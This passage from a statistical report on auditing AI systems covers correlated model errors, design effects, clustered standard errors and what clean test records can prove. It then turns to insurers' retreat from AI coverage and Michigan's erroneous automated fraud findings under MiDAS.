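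Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to choose a less similar model, by measuring how well the models' free-text responses to unrelated prompts compress together, after correcting for the mix of characters. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity of meaning did not predict the excess. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

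The average error correlation between pairs of models can hide questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models on two sets of questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on the first set, a mix of benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. If a single hidden factor produced these correlations, all 15 models should fail together on 0.11% of the first set and 0.50% of MMLU-Pro. They failed together on 3.3% (16 of 480) and 3.0% (6 of 200). The gap remained when the pool had only one model from each provider. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the gap. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D to a question whose key was B.

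Voting among models helps little when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Other studies report correlations on tasks without multiple-choice options. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for 568 forecasts. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared a subset of the ratings with ratings they made themselves.

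| Task | Source | Correlation between the errors of two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation problems, right or wrong | *The ORCA Benchmark* | 0.38 to 0.65 |
| Benchmark questions, right or wrong | *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 0.46 and 0.38 on average |
| Rough numeric estimates, size of error | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.37 to 0.60 on four data sets |
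| CV ratings, difference from a human rating | Kim and colleagues | about 0.65 |
| Forecasts, size of error | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.74 to 0.82 |

The last three rows compare the sizes of numeric errors, so they do not measure the ρ of an audit that counts outputs as right or wrong. They may also exaggerate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster errs in the same direction, and when a human rater has unusual views, every model differs from that rater in the same direction. Human forecasters face the same surprises, yet *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between them, though on other sets of questions.

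Some pairs of models make much less similar errors. Among AI judges, which assess other models' answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers but 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones. However, whether two models share a provider is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, from different developers, had more similar errors than any other pair, including two Qwen models of different sizes. The small models that made numeric estimates were also not distinguishably more correlated within a family than across families. Kim's company effect was small too, and it was not statistically significant for the CV ratings.

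### From test questions to ordinary use

Multiple-choice tests may overstate how correlated errors are in free text. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so models that are wrong choose the same answer more often than if they wrote freely. The options may also include a tempting mistake that neither model would have made unprompted. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's average self-consistency was 0.89 on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, but 0.46 on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers. The lower consistency on AIME does not reflect better performance, since the model's most common answer there was wrong 83% of the time.

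Multiple-choice tests may also understate correlation. Two models that lack the same knowledge may guess different letters, which looks like disagreement. A test also records only the chosen option, so it misses errors in written answers, such as a warning that every model leaves out. Goel and colleagues used only multiple choice because existing ways of scoring free text are sensitive to syntax and style.

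Using several versions of a program can reduce failures, but an organisation that assumed their errors were independent would overestimate the benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews two studies of code from several models or agents. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models made failures less correlated, but that reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

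None of these studies measured errors in ordinary use of a deployed system. The CV ratings came closest because Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job postings, but they wrote the prompts themselves and no employer acted on the results. Errors can be correlated to any degree at a given error rate, so a benchmark on which a model fails half the time cannot show how strongly its rarer everyday errors are correlated.

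A benchmark usually asks each question once per pass, but in ordinary traffic customers may ask the same one a hundred times a day. An organisation can estimate its own ρ by checking several answers to the same question, or several from the same conversation, in its records.

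## How much do dependent errors weaken an estimate or a clean record?

An auditor with an estimate of ρ, the correlation between the errors of two outputs in the same group, can calculate how much precision a grouped sample loses. Dependence also matters when an auditor checks outputs one after another and finds no errors. If errors come in runs, a long clean stretch is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it would be if errors were independent.

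### The design effect

Suppose an auditor picks 20 customers at random and checks 20 answers given to each. If errors tend to fall on the same customers, the sample's error rate is still right on average, but it varies more from sample to sample than if the auditor had drawn 400 answers individually. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

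To derive it, score each output 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With an error rate of p, each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One customer contributes m outputs, each with variance σ², and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². The variance of that customer's total is therefore mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The auditor chose the k customers independently, so their variances add up. Dividing by the square of the sample size, n = k × m, gives

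variance of the estimated error rate = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If errors are independent, the variance of the estimated error rate is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single observation and n is the sample size. If the sample consists of clusters of m outputs whose errors have correlation ρ within each cluster, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect.

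With 20 answers per customer and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 answers give an estimate about as precise as 83 independent ones would. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, grows with the square root of the design effect. At an error rate of 2%, it is 1.5 percentage points for the grouped sample, compared with 0.7 points for 400 independent answers.

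Spreading the same effort over more customers recovers most of the loss, while reading more from the same 20 customers achieves little:

| Customers | Answers from each | Answers checked | Design effect at ρ = 0.2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 4.8 | 83 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 40.8 | 98 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 1.8 | 222 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 |

However many answers the auditor reads from one customer, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is five in this example. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many outputs from a single group are worth n₀ independent ones:

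outputs needed = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ).

At ρ = 0.2, it takes 16 answers from one customer to match the precision of four independent answers. No number of answers from one customer can match the precision of five independent answers, because the denominator in the sample-size formula is then zero.

When groups differ in size, Kish's approximation uses the average size for m, which works if the sizes are similar. If one customer supplied 210 of the 400 answers and 19 others supplied ten each, the average would still be 20, but the sample would be worth only about 17 independent answers. The exact formula replaces m with a size-weighted average, the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total sample size, which is 115 here. In the documents that *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined, the average length was 14.8 sentences, but the size-weighted average was 26.4.

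### How large the loss is in practice

Studies of language models have found large design effects, mostly where many outputs answered the same prompt or came from the same template.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 responses by putting each of 120 prompts to four models five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. This loss doesn't apply to comparisons between models, which became more precise because all four answered the same prompts and a hard prompt affected them all.

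An extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment. Its questions are generated from a set of rules, about 45 to a rule, and a model that got one question right usually got the others from that rule right too. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896 over 30 models. The design effect was therefore about 40, and the whole test gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model scoring 75%, the 95% margin of error was 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions had been independent. In a rule-by-rule comparison of the leading models, none of the four closest pairs differed significantly.

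Repeated answers to the same question add the least information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The same calculation gives the effective number of judges in a panel of AI judges. Ding's GPT-4.1 data, where the correlation ρ was at least 0.57, imply that 50 answers to one science question were worth fewer than two independent answers for estimating the error rate over all such questions.

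*The Exceedance Design Effect* shows that the loss comes from how the auditor draws the sample. Using 946 documents whose sentences had scores from a model that finds names in text, the study measured how precisely a sample could locate a cutoff, such as the score that 95% of sentences fall below. Samples drawn sentence by sentence had an effective size of about 1,000 independent draws, as expected. Drawing whole documents reduced the effective size by a factor of 3.1 when 20% of sentences lay above the cutoff, 2.1 when 10% did and 1.6 when 5% did. The correlation within documents was the same under both methods, but single sentences drawn at random rarely came from the same document.

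The loss in that study also shrank as the event became rarer. If AI errors behave the same way, a ρ measured on a hard benchmark would overstate the loss in an audit of rare errors. But the study covered only one collection of documents, and a template that fails whenever someone uses it could produce errors that are both rare and strongly correlated.

### Clustered standard errors

The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from groups instead of single outputs. The social sciences have long used such clustered standard errors, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for tests of language models. The auditor does not need to estimate ρ first. For each group, the auditor subtracts the number of errors expected at the overall error rate from the number found, and squares the difference. The standard error is then

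(1/n) × √(sum over groups of (errors found − errors expected)²).

Suppose 8 of the 400 answers are wrong, an average of 0.4 errors per customer. If eight customers have one error each, the clustered standard error is 0.55 percentage points. If one customer has all eight errors, it is 1.95 points. The ordinary formula gives 0.7 points in both cases because it doesn't account for which customer each error belongs to.

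Miller compared the two formulas on results from Anthropic's models. The last two columns of the table follow from Miller's ratios, assuming groups of equal size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
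| MGSM (the same maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but adjusting for correlated errors within passages triples the standard error for DROP and increases it by only a tenth for RACE-H. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three for RACE-H, and its errors also seem more strongly correlated. An auditor can't safely assume that ρ, the correlation between errors within a group, is the same for a similar-looking task.

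Miller also calculated how much an auditor can reduce the variance of an estimate by asking each question several times. Suppose questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two-thirds. The design effect's ρ is 1/3 in this example, so repeated answers to one question are never worth more than three independent ones. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question and then calculating the standard error from those averages.

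Software now does these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes clustered standard errors. According to its documentation, all its methods are decades old.

Clustered standard errors are calculated from differences between groups, so they are unreliable when there are few groups, such as 20 customers. They also fail when the sample contains no errors, because every difference is then zero and the standard error is too. An auditor with a clean sample therefore needs another method.

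### A clean sample that comes in groups

If an auditor checks 400 independent answers and finds no errors, the rule of three (an upper bound of 3/n at 95% confidence) puts the error rate below 0.75%. If the answers instead came from 20 customers with ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size would be 83. Kaur warns against putting 83 into the same formula, which would raise the bound to about 3.6%, because the exact formula for a clean sample counts independent trials. The design effect describes a variance, and the effective sample size is usually not a whole number.

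Kaur recommends a model of the dependence itself, such as the beta-binomial, with error rates that vary between customers instead of between lots. When the average rate is p and ρ is 0.2, the parameter a is 4p and b is 4(1 − p). The chance that all 20 of a customer's answers are correct is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 19)/(a + b + 19).

At an average error rate of 2.0%, each customer has an 86% chance of a clean record, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The upper bound is therefore about 2.0%, nearly three times the rule of three's figure but well below the 3.6% from the shortcut.

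This calculation requires a value for ρ, which the auditor can't estimate from a sample without errors. The auditor has to take it from earlier audits that found errors, or try several values and report how the bound changes.

Kaur's examples concern red-team tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and their paraphrases. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With 25 per template it is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. These values are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure ρ for any published test.

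Grouping can also obscure which rate a test has measured. In the Claude 2 model card, four of 328 adversarial prompts led to a harmful response. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harm. But users receive individual responses, and the testers sampled five per prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response.

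In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none reported with the correlation between errors needed to interpret it.

### What a clean test can prove about rare harms

Even if every prompt is independent, a clean test may reveal little about rare harms. Kaur measures its value by how far it should shift an auditor's belief between two possibilities, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. With n clean prompts, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by the factor

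[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Suppose the auditor initially considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, because models with either rate would often pass.

| Higher rate, p | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that a model with rate p passes 520 prompts |
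|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur claims that clean tests could not show the absence of a harm that rare, but does not claim that any particular harm is. The prompt counts in the table are best cases, because correlated prompts make a clean result more likely at any given harm rate and so raise every count.

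Safety tests are still useful despite this result, and Kaur argues against people who call them worthless. A clean test of 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. At that rate, it shifts belief more than a single harmful answer would, but below about 0.13%, the single harmful answer is stronger evidence.

A skilled attacker may get more evidence from far fewer trials. Suppose, as Kaur does, that a campaign of attacks would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attacker bases each prompt on the answers to earlier ones, which makes the results strongly dependent. The 90% and 10% rates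 are hypothetical, and a developer could estimate the real ones only by running the same campaign against models known to be safe or unsafe.

### Consecutive outputs without an error

Some auditors can't sample at random from a finished lot. They watch a system as it runs and want to infer its error rate from an unbroken record of correct outputs. The order of the outputs then matters, because a fault that lasts for a while produces a run of errors and leaves long clean stretches elsewhere.

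A 1973 model by the statistician Klotz describes dependent errors with two parameters, the error rate x and the probability λ that an error is followed by another. If λ equals x, errors are independent. If λ is larger, errors come in runs that last 1/(1 − λ) outputs on average.

For the overall rate to stay at x, the model must fix the probability q that an error follows a correct output. An output can be wrong after a wrong one, with probability xλ, or after a correct one, with probability (1 − x)q. These must add up to x, so

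q = x(1 − λ) / (1 − x).

A clean record of n outputs requires the first output to be correct and each later one to follow a correct output without an error. Its probability is

(1 − x) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If x = 1% and errors are independent, the probability of 300 clean outputs in a row is 4.9%. If λ is 0.9, q falls from 1% to about 0.1% and that probability rises to 73%, so a system that is wrong 1% of the time would usually pass.

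| λ, with an error rate of 1% | Average length of a run of errors | Chance that 300 consecutive outputs are clean | Clean outputs needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1.01 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21.8% | 591 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73.2% | 2,956 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96.1% | about 29,600 |
| 1 | endless | 99% | impossible |

The values in the last column grow roughly in line with the average length of a run. A clean record puts an upper limit on how often runs of errors begin, but the error rate also depends on how long those runs last. If λ is 0.9, 300 consecutive clean outputs support only a claim that the error rate is below about 8.8%, compared with 1% under the rule of three. If λ is 1, a system that starts with a correct output never makes an error, so checking more outputs adds no information.

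### When confidence rises and then falls

To use the model, the auditor needs λ, which is unknown, and a clean record gives little information about it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether failures are independent. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as a prior distribution for the failure rate and the probability that failures are positively correlated. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with those statements, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

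Salako and Zhao's example uses a target for the hardwired secondary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. They imagined three assessors who began between 60% and 83% confident that the system met the target. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation, in which failures cluster, and 5% to negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate.

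At first, confidence grew at almost the same pace whether or not the calculation included doubts about independence. As the clean record lengthened, confidence under strict independence approached certainty. The conservative confidence rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this fall must eventually happen if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation.

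A simpler version, based on their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), makes the reason visible. Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, ten times better than the target, and again has 5% doubts in each direction. In the worst case, these beliefs reduce to three possibilities:

- The failure rate is one in 100,000, with probability 75%.
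- The rate is just over the target of one in 10,000 and failures are independent, with probability 20%.
- The rate is just over the target and λ is 1, with probability 5%.

The doubt about negative correlation is part of the 75% and has no visible effect. Under the three possibilities, the probability of a clean record over n demands is about 0.99999ⁿ, 0.9999ⁿ and 0.9999 respectively. Bayes' theorem then gives the following confidence that the system meets its target.

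| Consecutive demands without failure | Confidence, independence certain | Confidence, with 5% doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 42.8% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At first, the clean record mainly counts against a bad system with independent failures, which would probably have failed by now, so confidence rises. After about 35,000 demands, that possibility has little weight left. But even a good system fails occasionally, and 300,000 clean demands would be surprising if its failure rate were one in 100,000. They would not be surprising if λ were 1, because such a system would almost certainly succeed on every demand, and otherwise fail on every one. The possibility that λ is 1 therefore keeps nearly all its weight while the others shrink.

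The same thing can happen when correlation is less than perfect. In this example, it happens whenever λ is above 0.9, because runs of failures then begin less often in the bad system than single failures do in the good one. Salako and Zhao also mention more ordinary causes of a misleading record. The test cases may all have been easy, or the procedure for checking answers may be missing failures. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem, so they advise assessors to look for other evidence to rule them out.

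The fall in confidence is a worst case. An assessor who could justify a fuller set of beliefs might remain confident throughout, and the fall does not mean that a long clean record shows a system is bad. The calculation does show that little of the confidence comes from the record itself when the errors may not be independent.

### When assuming independence does little harm

Assuming independence makes little difference while the record is short compared with the target. In the table, the two calculations differ by only 3.5 points after 10,000 demands. Doubts about negative correlation also hardly matter if there are no failures, because a system that alternates between success and failure would soon fail. Salako and Zhao cite Chen and Mills, who found that a modest positive correlation gives bounds close to those for independent tests.

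Judging a system by a clean record is also safer when the system might have no faults. Salako and Zhao's second paper considers a nuclear protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it is perfect. A perfect system never fails, so perfection explains a long clean record as well as perfect correlation does. With a 5% doubt about positive correlation, the conservative confidence rises to about 93% and stays there. They do not extend this to self-driving cars because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to language models.

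For systems that can't be perfect, a clean record supports a low bound on the failure rate only if doubt about independence is very small. In one of their examples, with 100,000 clean tests and a lowest plausible failure rate of one in 100,000, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to one in ten.

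A few failures can help an assessor become confident in a system. If the system fails once or twice and then succeeds for a long time, λ can't be 1, because a perfectly correlated system would have kept failing. Conservative confidence can then approach certainty, although this takes many more successes, and more still if the failures were consecutive. This doesn't work if the assessor's initial belief in positive correlation was too strong.

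### Random selection breaks up runs

The Klotz model describes consecutive operation. If an auditor instead draws outputs at random from the records of a long period, the position of the errors does not matter, as in any finished lot, but the sample supports no conclusion about later outputs. If 1% of a million outputs are wrong, in runs averaging ten, the chance that 300 random draws are all clean is 4.9%, compared with about 73% for 300 consecutive outputs. In the Klotz model with λ = 0.9, the correlation between errors is 0.90 for neighbouring outputs but less than 0.01 for outputs 50 places apart. Random draws of 300 from a million are usually thousands of places apart.

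## Is a flaw that affects every output easy to catch?

A flaw that affects every output, or a large share of them, is the easiest kind to detect, because almost any sample contains an example of it. If a model puts an outdated legal notice at the foot of every letter, an auditor can find the fault by reading any one of them. Financial auditors sometimes test an automated control only once for the same reason. Such a flaw is also among the most damaging to detect late, because errors accumulate as fast as the system produces output.

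### How long detection takes

Suppose that a fraction q of outputs is wrong and that the auditor reviews a random fraction f of them as the system produces them. Each output then has a probability of f × q of being an error that the auditor sees, so the first one arrives, on average, after

1 / (f × q)

outputs. If the auditor reviews 1% of outputs and half of all outputs are wrong, this is 200 outputs. With bad luck it takes longer, and about 5% of the time the auditor has still seen no error after 598 outputs.

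The average number of errors that occur before the auditor sees one does not depend on how common the errors are. Each wrong output has a probability f of entering the sample, so when f is 1%, the first sampled error is on average the 100th to occur. This is true whether a flaw affects half of all outputs or one in 2,000, though the common flaw reaches 100 errors much sooner.

This calculation assumes that someone reads each sampled output immediately. If sampled outputs wait in a queue while the system produces L more, another q × L errors occur. The table shows the effect for a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day, 1% of which are reviewed two days later.

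| Share of outputs wrong | Average outputs until a sampled error | Time this takes | Errors by then | Errors when someone reads it, two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 14 minutes | 100 | 20,100 |
| 50% | 200 | 29 minutes | 100 | 10,100 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4.8 hours | 100 | 1,100 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 2 days | 100 | 200 |
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 20 days | 100 | 110 |

For a flaw in half of all outputs, nearly all the damage happens while outputs wait for review. Doubling the reviewed share to 2% would prevent about 50 errors, while shortening the wait by a day would prevent 5,000. But for a flaw in one output in 2,000, a larger sample prevents far more errors than a faster review. A reviewer with a backlog can get some of the benefit of speed without doing more reviews by reading a few of the newest outputs first. If half of them are wrong, five random ones will all be correct only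 3% of the time.

A single error may not alarm anyone if the system always makes a few. An auditor who reviews 100 outputs a day expects to find one error a day at a normal error rate of 1%. But a jump to 50% becomes obvious after about six reviews, which take about an hour and a half at that pace. Those six would contain three errors on average, and at the normal rate, three or more errors in six reviews would happen about once in 50,000 times.

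### The same average with a different risk

An organisation that expects 100 errors among 10,000 outputs may plan to handle about 100 complaints. How far the actual number strays from 100 depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. By the same reasoning that gives the design effect, the variance of the total number of errors among N outputs is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ now applies to every pair of outputs in the lot. The standard deviation is the square root of this. In the table, every row has an average of 100 errors.

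| How the errors arise | ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 200 errors | Chance of more than 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output is wrong 1% of the time, independently | 0 | 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| The lot's error rate varies as in the Beta(1, 99) example | 0.01 | 100 | 13.5% | 0.003% |
| All 10,000 are wrong 1% of the time, and otherwise none | 1 | 995 | 1% | 1% |

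If errors are independent, an organisation can plan for 70 to 130 of them and will almost never need more capacity. In the all-or-nothing case, the number of errors is never close to 100. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small audit, makes the standard deviation ten times as large as under independence.

Past audits are a poor guide to the risk that a whole lot is wrong. If each day's lot is either all right or all wrong, with a 1% chance of being all wrong, 100 days pass without a bad lot about 37% of the time, and the audit records then show an error rate of zero. But each lot is very easy to audit, because correctly checking one output before the lot goes out shows whether all 10,000 are right or wrong.

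### How insurers responded

Insurers depend on losses not all happening at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year, so their insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $25 million will almost always be enough. If all 1,000 firms rely on one model, and a single flaw in it would cause every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

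In November 2025, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* reported that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times he thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. He was worried about a failure in a widely used model that would lead to thousands of claims at once, which he called "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

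The insurers probably had motives other than correlation. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, which would worry an insurer even if the losses were independent. AIG also said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet, while WR Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

Since then, exclusions have become easier to adopt. Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced forms that took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, under one form a firm's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or advertising claims arising from generative AI. The law firm Jones Day, in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), pointed out that the general liability exclusion is optional and that many existing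 policies still cover losses from AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That count does not measure how many customers have an exclusion in their policy.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but the amounts are small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The same article quotes the head of a specialist insurer saying that cover worth billions does not exist. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act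 for nuclear accidents.

The Hindustan Times article describes the tests that insurers run before selling such policies as a kind of audit, because the tests often simulate how likely a model is to make errors. These tests can estimate the average error rate, but the same average can come with a standard deviation of 10 or 995. To price the risk, an insurer also needs to know how many of its customers use the same model and whether they would receive a faulty update on the same day.

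### Michigan's fraud findings

A correct check of a few dozen outputs will almost always expose a flaw that affects most outputs. When such a flaw lasts for months, it is usually because nobody samples, the reviews come too late, or the check does not count the flaw as an error, and rarely because the sample is too small. These three causes all played a part in Michigan.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a program called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but fixed rules can repeat an error as reliably as a model can.

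The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by people the agency had accused, describes how MiDAS worked. MiDAS compared what employers had paid with what claimants had reported, and when it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the program recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same when a claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also wrote that she had not given false information on purpose. The program had no way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. After a fraud finding, the claimant owed the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times their value, and the agency could collect the money from tax refunds and wages.

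The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud cases from this period that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

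Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The higher figure that people often quote, 93%, comes from an earlier stage of the review, when 20,965 of 22,427 cases had been reversed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency began with cases decided by the computer, so they were not a random sample of all the fraud findings, and the rate fell as the review moved on to the others.

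A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of the people concerned had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, the accusation and the penalty were wrong.

By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to one practice: employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she had reported no wages. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed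 the practice. The agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence.

A small sample would have exposed the problem within days. MiDAS made about 60 of the computer-decided findings a day, and 85% of them were wrong. An auditor who correctly checked 1% of them would, on average, have found the first error by the time MiDAS had made about 118, which took two days. Twenty random cases would have contained 17 errors on average.

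But the automated process, from the first flag to the collection of money, had no step where anyone checked a sample. CSG, a consulting company advising the agency, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it issue them.

Fraud findings received outside review when a claimant appealed, but many people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed. The state's Auditor General found that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings and that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The judges' figure probably exaggerates the error rate, because people who think the agency has wronged them are more likely to appeal. It was still a very strong warning, but the backlog delayed it. In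 August 2015 the agency took back 8,500 cases for its own staff to review. By late September, they had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). One person they cleared had collected $6,800 in benefits and faced a bill of $27,000.

Earlier sampling might not have helped if the checkers had used the agency's rules. Those rules treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, so a checker who applied them would have approved the finding. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they used the same rules, and the review reversed 44% of the findings in cases that had gone to an investigator.

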